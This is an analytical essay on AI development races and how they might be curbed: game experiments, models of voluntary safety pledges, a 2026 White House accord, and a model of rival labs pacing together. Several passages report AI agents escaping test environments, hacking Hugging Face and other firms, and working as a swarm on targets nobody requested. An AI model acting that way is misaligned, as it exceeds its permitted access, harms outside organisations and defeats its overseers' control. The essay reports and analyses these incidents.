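The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. After two safe moves, a player who was one step behind had 34% higher odds of an unsafe move than one who was level. The p-value is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the first move of the race. After a player's own unsafe move, being a step behind was instead associated with lower odds of another, by 16% if the rival had been safe and 19% if the rival had also been unsafe. A simpler regression, which estimates a single effect of position for all situations, shows no increase in unsafe moves among players who were behind.

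A player's position in the race could still affect how safely they play, even if these numbers don't show it. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so the players in front tend to be those who were careless anyway. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. To separate the effect of position from the players' existing carelessness, the researchers would have to give some players a head start at random.

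The rules also gave trailing players a special reason to be careless. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up earned an extra 1.4 units from every unsafe move at no risk. In real AI development, a developer in second place can also have an accident.

Studies of other contests suggest that risk-taking depends on how far behind a competitor is. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, which makes their risk-taking easy to measure. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that weightlifters just behind the leaders took greater risks. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking peaked at sixth place and declined below it. But *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments*, a study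 of professional teams, found no sign that the trailing side takes the extra risks that theory predicts.

In experiments on research races, players who fall behind often give up rather than try harder. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found that stronger competition made players who were level invest more and players who were behind invest less, especially when time was short. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* assigned starting positions, and its followers made the least effort. In an earlier patent race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. Catching up costs money in these experiments, whereas in the AI race the faster move also pays more immediately. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a lagging developer would skip precautions,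 but they make it doubtful that every developer who falls behind tries harder.

### A model fitted afterward

Because players seemed to react to each other, Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and one always plays unsafe. The other two open with a safe and an unsafe move, respectively, and then copy the rival's previous move. As in the earlier race models, higher-earning strategies spread by imitation.

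Always playing safe does badly here at every level of risk, because a rival can open with one unsafe move, stay half a step ahead and win the prize. At a risk of 10%, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe. At 60% it is to open unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to open safe and then copy. This last strategy succeeds partly through a quirk of the rules, under which the loser avoids the setback risk. A player who opens safe against an always-unsafe rival loses the race, as in the earlier model, but here earns 16.6 units over nine rounds, compared with 6.8 from matching the rival throughout.

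With strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People played unsafely 56% to 64% of the time. To fit their behavior, the researchers had to weaken imitation until players had only a 62% chance of switching to a strategy that earned 50 units more than another, and let players try a random strategy 5% of the time. The fitted model reproduces the small difference in unsafe play between risks of 60% and 90%, and the larger gap between those and 10%. But players who picked among the four strategies at random would be unsafe exactly half the time, so adding this much noise pulls the predictions toward the observed range whether or not people used these strategies. The researchers also chose the strategies after looking at the same data. The model shows how copying could sustain unsafe play, but its fit adds little evidence that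 copying did so in the experiment.

### Private risk and visible rivals

Raising the maximum risk by 50% made no difference to how people played, while a single unsafe move by a rival was associated with much higher odds of an unsafe reply. This might suggest that incentives would do more by changing what developers see their rivals do than by raising developers' private risk. Fernández Domingos and Han accordingly recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development.

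The researchers set the risk themselves but only observed how players responded to rivals. Every player saw the same information about the other, so the experiment cannot show what happens when rivals become more or less visible. If people do copy each other, visibility would spread whatever level of care is already common among companies. In a formal model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), revealing rivals' capabilities can likewise either calm a race or lead close competitors to cut safety drastically.

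The two approaches can also reinforce each other. A penalty that makes one company careful gives its rivals a careful company to copy, so copying should multiply the effect of any penalty that works. In the experiment, players behaved no differently at a 90% risk than at 60%, even though the higher risk applied to both players, so there was no effect for copying to multiply. This counts against relying on ever larger penalties, at least when the penalty is a risk that only the winner faces. A fine for each unsafe move would be more certain and arrive sooner, but the experiment did not include one.

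The stakes were small as well. An unsafe move earned an extra 2.8 pence, and a setback could cost a winner little more than £2. People may take a risk with £2 that they would not take with a company. Companies also decide through boards, lawyers and investors, and they have to survive the result. *Motivation and Ability* (2024), which combines experiments with company records, found that risk-taking by underperforming firms depends jointly on their motivation, ability, focus of attention and concern about survival. A developer's position in the race would be only one of several influences on the risks it takes.

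Nobody seems to have published a replication with new participants. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which shares both researchers with the original study, reproduced the main regression coefficients to within 0.002. It used the same data, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether new participants would behave the same way. It also had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, their rate of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. These rates can be compared because the rules were the same, but they don't show why the models or people chose their moves. In a separate check, a small Qwen model recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not run that check on the seven models, so it is unclear how well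 those models could follow the race, and their results cannot replace a second human experiment.

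## Voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them

A company may be more willing to take precautions if it can trust its rivals to take them too. Rivals can build that trust by signing a pledge, as long as the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such a pledge to the race model. Before a race, two companies each decide whether to promise to make only safe moves. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. A signer that then skips precautions faces a penalty, while a company that refused to sign can skip them without penalty.

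Voluntary pledges with penalties are meant to avoid over-regulation without requiring a regulator to estimate the risk of a setback. Companies judge for themselves whether they would do better if both were careful, and only those that break their pledge face a penalty.

### Five strategies

Each company in the model follows one of five strategies. Han and colleagues abbreviate "always safe" as AS and "always unsafe" as AU, although the signers' behavior is a little more complicated than these labels suggest.

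| Strategy | Signs? | If both companies signed | If either refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe non-signer (AS-out) | No | – | Safe |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lenient signer (AS-in) | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
| Enforcer (PS) | Yes | Safe, punishes cheats | Unsafe |

As in the earlier model of penalties, an enforcer lowers a pledge-breaker's speed by β and its own by α. Lenient signers leave enforcement to others.

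The prize, the length of the race and the speed advantage are also the same as before (*B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *s* = 1.5). Imitation is strong at the main setting, λ = 1, where a company has a more than 99% chance of copying one that earns 5 more. The results also hold when λ is ten times smaller or larger. Signing costs a company ε per round, but the figures below don't include this cost.

### Why risk-takers stay out when the risk is low

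At a setback risk of 0.1, an open risk-taker earns 69.3 per round against either another open risk-taker or an enforcer, because an enforcer also skips precautions when the two have no pledge. Enforcers earn only 51 per round against each other. Companies copy the higher earners, so they stop signing pledges, and the industry takes the risks that earn it the most. If companies could not opt out, an efficient penalty would keep all of their earnings at 51 per round.

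A voluntary pledge improves on a penalty for every unsafe move only if the companies bear most of the harm themselves. Companies will refuse to sign even when outsiders' losses outweigh what the companies gain from speed, because those losses don't affect their earnings, whereas the penalty would have made them careful. The pledge removes the regulation that companies consider excessive, which includes some worthwhile regulation when outsiders suffer much of the harm.

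### Why companies sign in the dilemma zone

At a risk of 0.6, in the dilemma zone, a careless company earns 61 against a safe one, while two safe companies earn 51 each. The pledge takes away the 61, because honest signers are careful only with other signers:

| | Rival is an enforcer | Rival is an open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer** | 51 | 30.8 |
| **Open risk-taker** | 30.8 | 30.8 |

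An open risk-taker can no longer overtake a careful signer, so it earns 30.8 against any opponent. An enforcer also earns 30.8 against a risk-taker, but it earns 51 against another enforcer. Signing is therefore worth up to 20.2 per round, and companies will sign unless ε is larger than that. If enforcers were careful with everyone, they would earn 0.6 against a non-signer, which would earn 61.

If we ignore the small income from early products, enforcers do better than open risk-takers when *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is also when companies as a group do better by being safe. A company that looks only at its own earnings will therefore sign if and only if both companies would earn more by both being safe. I think this is the best argument for the design, because no regulator has to estimate the risk, although the companies do and may be wrong.

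A drawback of the threat to be careless is that signers have to carry it out whenever a rival refuses to sign. A race between an enforcer and a risk-taker is just as dangerous as one between two risk-takers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which lenient signers take precautions even when a rival hasn't signed. Overall safety was similar, but enforcers in that version still skipped precautions with non-signers, so the result doesn't show that the threat is unnecessary.

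### When cheats survive

Being careless with non-signers does not stop a company from signing and then cheating. At a risk of 0.6, a company that cheats earns 61 against a lenient signer, which earns 0.6. Only a penalty can prevent this, and its effect depends on how much the enforcer loses by imposing it.

Suppose first that punishment is efficient, with α = 0.3 and β = 1. The cheat slows to a speed of 0.5 and the enforcer to 0.7, so the enforcer wins after about 142 rounds and earns about 70 per round. In a population of cheats, who earn 30.8 from each other, a single enforcer does best and the others copy it.

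With α = 1 and β = 1, punishment hurts both companies equally. The enforcer stops after the first round, while the cheat continues at a speed of 0.5 and eventually collects the prize. A lone enforcer among cheats earns almost nothing, so cheats can persist, and Han and colleagues find them in the population at these values. They conclude that signers need an effective way to punish violations, perhaps by damaging the violator's public reputation.

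The payoffs also suggest that, as in the earlier model of penalties, companies that don't punish can replace enforcers by chance while everyone is acting safely, and cheats then take over. A population of cheats is no safer than one of open risk-takers and earns no more, so it can drift into open risk-taking, after which enforcers can return.

Even so, the pledge helps at a risk of 0.6, where companies are careless less often with the pledge than with penalties alone for most of the penalty sizes that Han and colleagues tried. At risks of 0.75 and 0.9, the pledge makes little difference. Safe behavior dominates either way, and the most common strategy is to be safe without signing.

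### Punishment by an institution

In another version, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations punishes companies that break their pledges. No company has to slow itself down to punish another, so the model has no enforcers and only four strategies. Lenient signers are no longer free riders, because companies no longer do the punishing.

The results resemble those with punishment by rivals, but the size of the penalty matters. If the institution slows cheats by 1, they move at half the speed of an honest signer. If it slows them by 0.5, they move as fast as an honest signer and still avoid the cost of safety. They may win, since they gain half a step before the penalty begins. Han and colleagues find less safety in the dilemma zone with this weaker penalty.

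When the institution penalizes every unsafe move, a weaker penalty at least reduces over-regulation. With a pledge there is less reason to be lenient, because companies that want to take risks can decline to sign. The institution could therefore set a high penalty for breaking the pledge, provided that it rarely penalizes honest signers by mistake. The model assumes that such mistakes never happen and that companies always know who has signed and who has cheated. It also leaves out the cost of running the institution.

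### More than two companies

The pledge in the model covers two companies, but an AI developer has many rivals. In a race at a risk of 0.6 between two signers and one open risk-taker, if the signers keep their pledge to each other, the risk-taker wins the whole prize and earns about 60 per round on average, while the signers earn little more than their income from early products. The signers could instead release each other from the pledge whenever a serious rival stays out, but then one refusal is enough to make the entire industry careless. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more companies, but they leave group pledges to future work.

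They also argue that ordinary contracts could enforce the pledge, whereas the Windfall Clause, a proposal for developers to promise in advance to share enormous profits with society, would require substantial new legal mechanisms. Contracts make the pledge easier to start, but a court asked to enforce one would have to decide whether a company's testing or security counted as a breach. That decision would depend heavily on how precisely the companies had defined their obligations to each other.

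Another possible penalty is withholding approval to release a product. Vaccine developers can't collect their prize until they convince the authorities that they followed the safety procedures, but AI developers can usually release their products without approval. Requiring approval would put the whole prize at risk, a far larger penalty than a fine on the earnings from one round. However, the requirement would also apply to companies that never signed a pledge, and it could delay harmless products.

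### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the industry's most prominent current pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The pact is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

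The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
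- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Among the signers, Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

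Six competitors signed the accord, but its reported terms don't make one company's duties depend on what the others do, and a company that stays out loses nothing. In the model, that dependence is what makes signing attractive. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed earlier White House commitments in 2023, are not among the six, and neither is any Chinese developer.

Competitors will also find it hard to see whether a signer is keeping to the accord. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the other signers. The accord does not set a level of risk that every company must stay below. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so two companies whose controls are meant to achieve very different things could both pass.

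The agreement carries no specific penalty for a breach. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could pursue people who misuse the models, but misuse by outsiders is different from a company skipping an audit.

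In the model, a pledge like this has a penalty of zero. A company that signs and cheats still earns 61 against an honest rival at a risk of 0.6, so the pledge wouldn't change anyone's behavior in the dilemma zone. This result probably understates the effect of a pledge on real companies, which also care about their reputation with customers, staff and investors. Some accidents also come from mistakes that a company would want to prevent, and an auditor can find these mistakes even if nobody is trying to cheat.

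The board committee might help with one such failure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's staff had apparently seen the danger, so another internal check would have added little unless its findings reached someone who could overrule the executives. A committee of independent directors could overrule them if its members were willing.

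The accord is unlikely to slow companies down much, because it calls for monitoring and audits but not for a fixed delay or government permission before a release. (Federal review before release is a separate voluntary scheme.) The low risk of over-regulation is presumably part of the accord's appeal to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

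The signers and the White House disagree about how much the accord settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said much the same. The text allows for that view, since it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

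### How earlier promises held up

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments that carried no penalty for breaking them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the promises were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

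Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 signers against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company has good reasons not to publish its security details, so a low score for protecting weights doesn't prove that the weights were easy to steal. But it does mean that outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to be careful, couldn't confirm that the company had kept its promise. The study also can't show whether the companies would have done what earned them high scores even if they had made no commitments.

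According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The United States still has no such federal law, and the 2026 accord is also voluntary.

Companies have also withdrawn promises they made on their own. In 2018, after employees protested a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites this example to argue that a company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, with few immediate consequences. This flexibility was useful if the change was justified, as Wildeford allows it may have been, but it also means that rivals can't rely on such a promise.

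Anthropic's case is closer to the race model. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

Under its old promise, Anthropic was something like the safe non-signer in the model, careful whatever its rivals did. At a risk of 0.6, a safe non-signer earns 0.6 per round while a careless rival earns 61, so the model would predict that a company under pressure gives up this strategy. Anthropic's new policy is closer to an honest signer's, because some of its promises apply only if competitors also have strong safety measures. But Anthropic has no partner bound by the same terms, and the accord doesn't provide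 one, since it never defines strong safety measures and has no penalty for a company without them.

None of this proves that competition forced the change. A company that wanted to move faster could give the same reason, and Anthropic could rewrite the policy without anyone else's consent. In November it announced a delay of at least six weeks, so it was still willing to slow down after dropping its promise to pause. Still, rivals and the public have less to rely on than when the promise was unconditional.

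### Making a breach expensive

Courts could give voluntary pledges some force even without a new law. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a precaution can become the standard once it is common in the industry and experts support it. A company that ignores the precaution and causes harm is then more likely to lose in court. Negligence law also has an advantage over the penalties in the model, which never apply to non-signers. A careless company might be liable whether or not it signed, because a precaution doesn't have to be universal to count as standard practice.

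The same prospect could discourage companies from making precise promises, because each promise helps set the standard by which a court may later judge the company. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred and someone has traced it to the company. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit relies partly on a California computer-fraud law, so existing law can expose a developer to costs that the accord does not.

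Companies could also back their pledges with deposits. In the earlier example, companies A and B each gained $15 million by skipping precautions. Suppose both deposit $40 million with a third party and lose it if an independent auditor finds a breach. Even if the auditor catches only half of all breaches, the expected loss of $20 million exceeds the gain, so both do better by keeping the pledge. The forfeited money shouldn't go to the rival, which would then profit from false accusations. The auditor would have to report to both companies, which would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach. The September accord already calls for auditors but lacks the shared report, the definition of a breach and the deposit.

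But companies will sign such an agreement only if it makes them richer. If A and B each expected to lose less than $10 million from an accident because other people would bear the rest of the loss, they would earn more if both skipped precautions, so neither would post a deposit. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, makes a similar objection to the accord in a statement that Duball quotes. He argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

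The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written before the accord, likewise warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could lead to a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability. Wildeford would start with voluntary rules and make them binding later, as happened in aviation, where airlines' own safety practices became the basis for federal regulation. This lets regulators learn which precautions work before requiring them, which reduces the risk of over-regulation. However, aviation had decades to do this, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time with AI. The approach also needs a government that might legislate, because companies have less reason to keep a voluntary promise if they don't expect a law to replace it. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

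## When rival companies would slow down together

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about slowing the whole industry at once. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They worried mainly that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

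*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has a copy of the list of signers from the first day. The list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI.

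A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement and called for an immediate slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a swarm on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

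That forecast is a personal judgment, but his argument about what to do with the extra time doesn't depend on the exact date. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

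His plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second requires rivals to trust each other, and they could make a lot of money by breaking that trust.

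### Two companies and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid one. In the main race model of Han and colleagues, by contrast, an accident ruins only the careless company.

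At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, where 1 is racing and 0 is a pause. Its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, which the companies cannot change. This progress sets a safety threshold. There is no risk while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company passes it, the hazard rate becomes positive and may rise as that company moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

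Until a disaster happens, company 1 earns a profit per unit of time of

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

and company 2 earns the same with the subscripts swapped. (α, β and the other letters have new meanings in this model.) A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies become richer when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which has to exceed α − β to keep the totals finite.

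Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A company that follows the racing strategy always moves at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, companies that are level race up to the safety threshold and then both advance at speed *g*, so that capability and safety move together. If they are already slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would cost too much. A company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it immediately, runs further ahead before waiting, or never waits, whichever is the most profitable response.

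### How much risk makes pacing worthwhile

Suppose both companies stand exactly at the safety threshold and each currently earns a profit of 1 per year. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no risk of disaster. The discounted value of all their future profits is

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard rate λ reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

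1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

When the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give the same value. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, or λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5, pacing costs them 0.05 a year in growth, so it is worthwhile if racing carries an effective hazard of at least 0.05 per year. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a constant hazard, the values look like this:

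| Hazard per year while racing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 10 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 55% | 10 | 7.7 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 10 | 4.8 |

These invented numbers illustrate how much danger a purely commercial company might accept. At a hazard of 0.04, the companies would still rather race, even though a decade of racing would end in disaster a third of the time. They count only their own lost profits, so any harm to others would justify pacing even at risks too low for the companies to choose it themselves. Slower progress would also delay benefits to the public, which the companies ignore except for the part they could have earned.

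The cutoff rises in proportion to α − β. If racing together raised profits twice as fast, the companies would accept twice the hazard.

### Why a better outcome may not happen

The condition above compares two joint outcomes, but no company can choose a joint outcome alone. If company A slows down and B keeps racing, A gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α instead of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because B's progress continues to reduce A's profits. With α at 0.30 and β at 0.20, A gives up 0.15 a year by slowing down alone, three times as much as if both slowed down. The hazard depends on the more capable company, so A can lower the risk by itself only if it is ahead. If the two start level, A's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk while B races.

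An outcome is an equilibrium if neither company can do better by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. In this example, the equilibria fall into three regions:

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

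Below the lower boundary, pacing cannot last. A company that races from the threshold is never behind, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. Since racing together is worth more than pacing together, the company will race instead of pacing. Above the upper boundary, a company with a small lead on the threshold would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would keep racing, because the risk it avoids is worth more than the lead it loses.

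Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Pacing can last if each company knows that its rival will race forever once either stops pacing. That threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But if both companies start out expecting a race, neither gains by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader waits for its rival to catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

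Axios calls the industry's position a classic prisoner's dilemma. When companies face such a dilemma only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the earlier example of companies A and B. Prospects are better in the middle region, because a company that trusts its rival to pace does best by pacing too. Companies there need reliable information about each other more than they need a penalty. Below the lower boundary, the companies face no dilemma between them, because both prefer the race and only outsiders would want them to stop.

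Waiting too long can also make pacing impossible. At a hazard of 0.08, the example companies would be willing to pause for about 2.3 years while safety caught up. If catching up took longer, they would race instead, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still facing most of the danger. If the incidents that alarmed Amodei mean that AI models have already passed the threshold, the model implies that a pause is needed, not just a slower pace. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

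Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the example fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so at a hazard of 0.08 pacing is the only remaining outcome. The model is probably too pessimistic in this respect, because its companies cannot raise *g*, whereas real ones can move engineers from capability work to safety work, as Anthropic did during its November delay.

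Assuming that only two companies compete is too optimistic, because it rules out anyone else passing the safety threshold while they wait. A pact among American developers would lower the hazard only while they remained the most capable. If a Chinese developer caught up and kept going, the hazard would depend on that developer's progress.

### Models that rivals cannot see

In the version described so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately, but real developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create risk. A company that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

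Below the lower boundary, pacing remains impossible whatever the lag. Above the upper boundary, it can last with any lag, although joint racing also becomes an equilibrium there when models are hidden. Between the two boundaries, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about six months at a hazard of 0.055, one year at 0.06 and three years at 0.08. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Once the lag is too long, the companies again face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to pace but each gains by cheating.

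Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track their internal progress. Under Amodei's first step, evaluators inside a company can look for dangerous behavior and also assure competitors that the company isn't racing in secret. They can give that assurance only if they tell competitors what they find. The auditors in September's White House accord report to the company's own board, which doesn't shorten the lag.

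### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. One of these is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to make or sell less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has this form, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

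Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the prospect of years of litigation and, if the company is found liable, damages of three times the plaintiff's actual loss.

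How risky a pause is legally depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the problem, fix it, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

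| Version | How a pause begins | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, because a court may treat the promise as illegal per se |

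The legally safest version of a joint pause is also the weakest, because it leaves out the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for leaving that would make a pause work. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement exists.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they never sign an agreement. Each watches the other and responds, and courts do not normally treat similar behavior alone as an agreement. Above the upper boundary, this might be enough for both to slow down. In the middle region, however, companies that expect a race must come to expect restraint instead. The obvious way to do that is to talk to each other, which is risky under antitrust law.

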